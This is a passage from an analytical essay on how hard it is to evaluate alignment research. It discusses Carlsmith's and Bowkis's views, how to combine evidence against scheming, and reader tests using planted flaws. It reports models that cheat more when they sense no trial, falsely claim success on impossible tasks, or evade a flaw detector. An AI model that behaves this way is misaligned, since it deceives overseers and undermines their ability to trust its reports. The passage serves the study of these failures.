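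The results are also hard to combine. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the odds start even and the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten rest on one assumption, so that they are all right or all wrong together, they may count as only one paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Somebody has to judge which case is closer to the truth, and a quiz on the ten papers would not show which it is.

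Carlsmith accepts much of this. He allows in his essay that alignment research might be especially hard to evaluate, and in a LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* he calls it "very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate". Another participant objected that he underestimates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. If so, the gap between the two fields is narrower, but mainly because capabilities research is harder to check, not because alignment research is easier.

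The main remaining disagreement is over whether methods that work on questions with known answers will also work when nobody knows the answer. Carlsmith suggests training a system on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still evaluate, as evidence of how it will do on even harder problems. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure success on a task that nobody can evaluate. Carlsmith's method can strengthen the case at each level of difficulty, but the final step, to tasks nobody can evaluate, is still an extrapolation. Individual experiments in alignment research can be about as easy to check as those in capabilities research, but Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger argument about the overall judgment that a system is safe.

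### Claims about a model and arguments about safety

The model that stopped cheating gives rise to claims of both kinds.

| Claim | How to check it | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The model cheats more when nothing suggests a trial | Run more trials | Within days |
| Its more capable successor will not cheat in real use | Release the successor and monitor it | After the decision to release |
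| Trials like these are good enough evidence for a release | No single experiment would settle it | Possibly never |

Readers' predictions can help test an explanation behind the first claim, because researchers can check them against new trials. Researchers can sometimes create an answer key without knowing how to do the task. For example, if a programming task is impossible, a model that claims to have completed it must be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on such tasks in 29% of samples, and that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45%.

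For the third claim, a reader test can show whether people understand the argument and its assumptions. This is useful to know about anyone who has to approve a release, but even a perfect score would not show that the assumptions are true.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for summaries of research. An AI agent would condense a large body of papers into a few new texts, and a second agent would try to predict the papers' conclusions from those texts alone. Better predictions would earn a higher score. The test measures how well the texts convey the papers' conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true, but it could still give human reviewers less to read, which is one of the proposal's aims.

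Carlsmith suggests that another way to get known answers is to plant subtle mistakes in conceptual arguments and see whether people can find them with AI help. To test explanations this way, a researcher could have people read one of two texts on a subject and then look for a planted flaw in a new argument. This takes no longer than an ordinary quiz and tests readers' judgment as well as their memory.

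But planted mistakes may not resemble the ones that matter. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity. An earlier version had distinguished flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Wen and colleagues' version did little better than chance on the model they had trained with RLHF. Researchers could use mistakes that models made on their own and people discovered later, but those would still leave out the mistakes that nobody has found.
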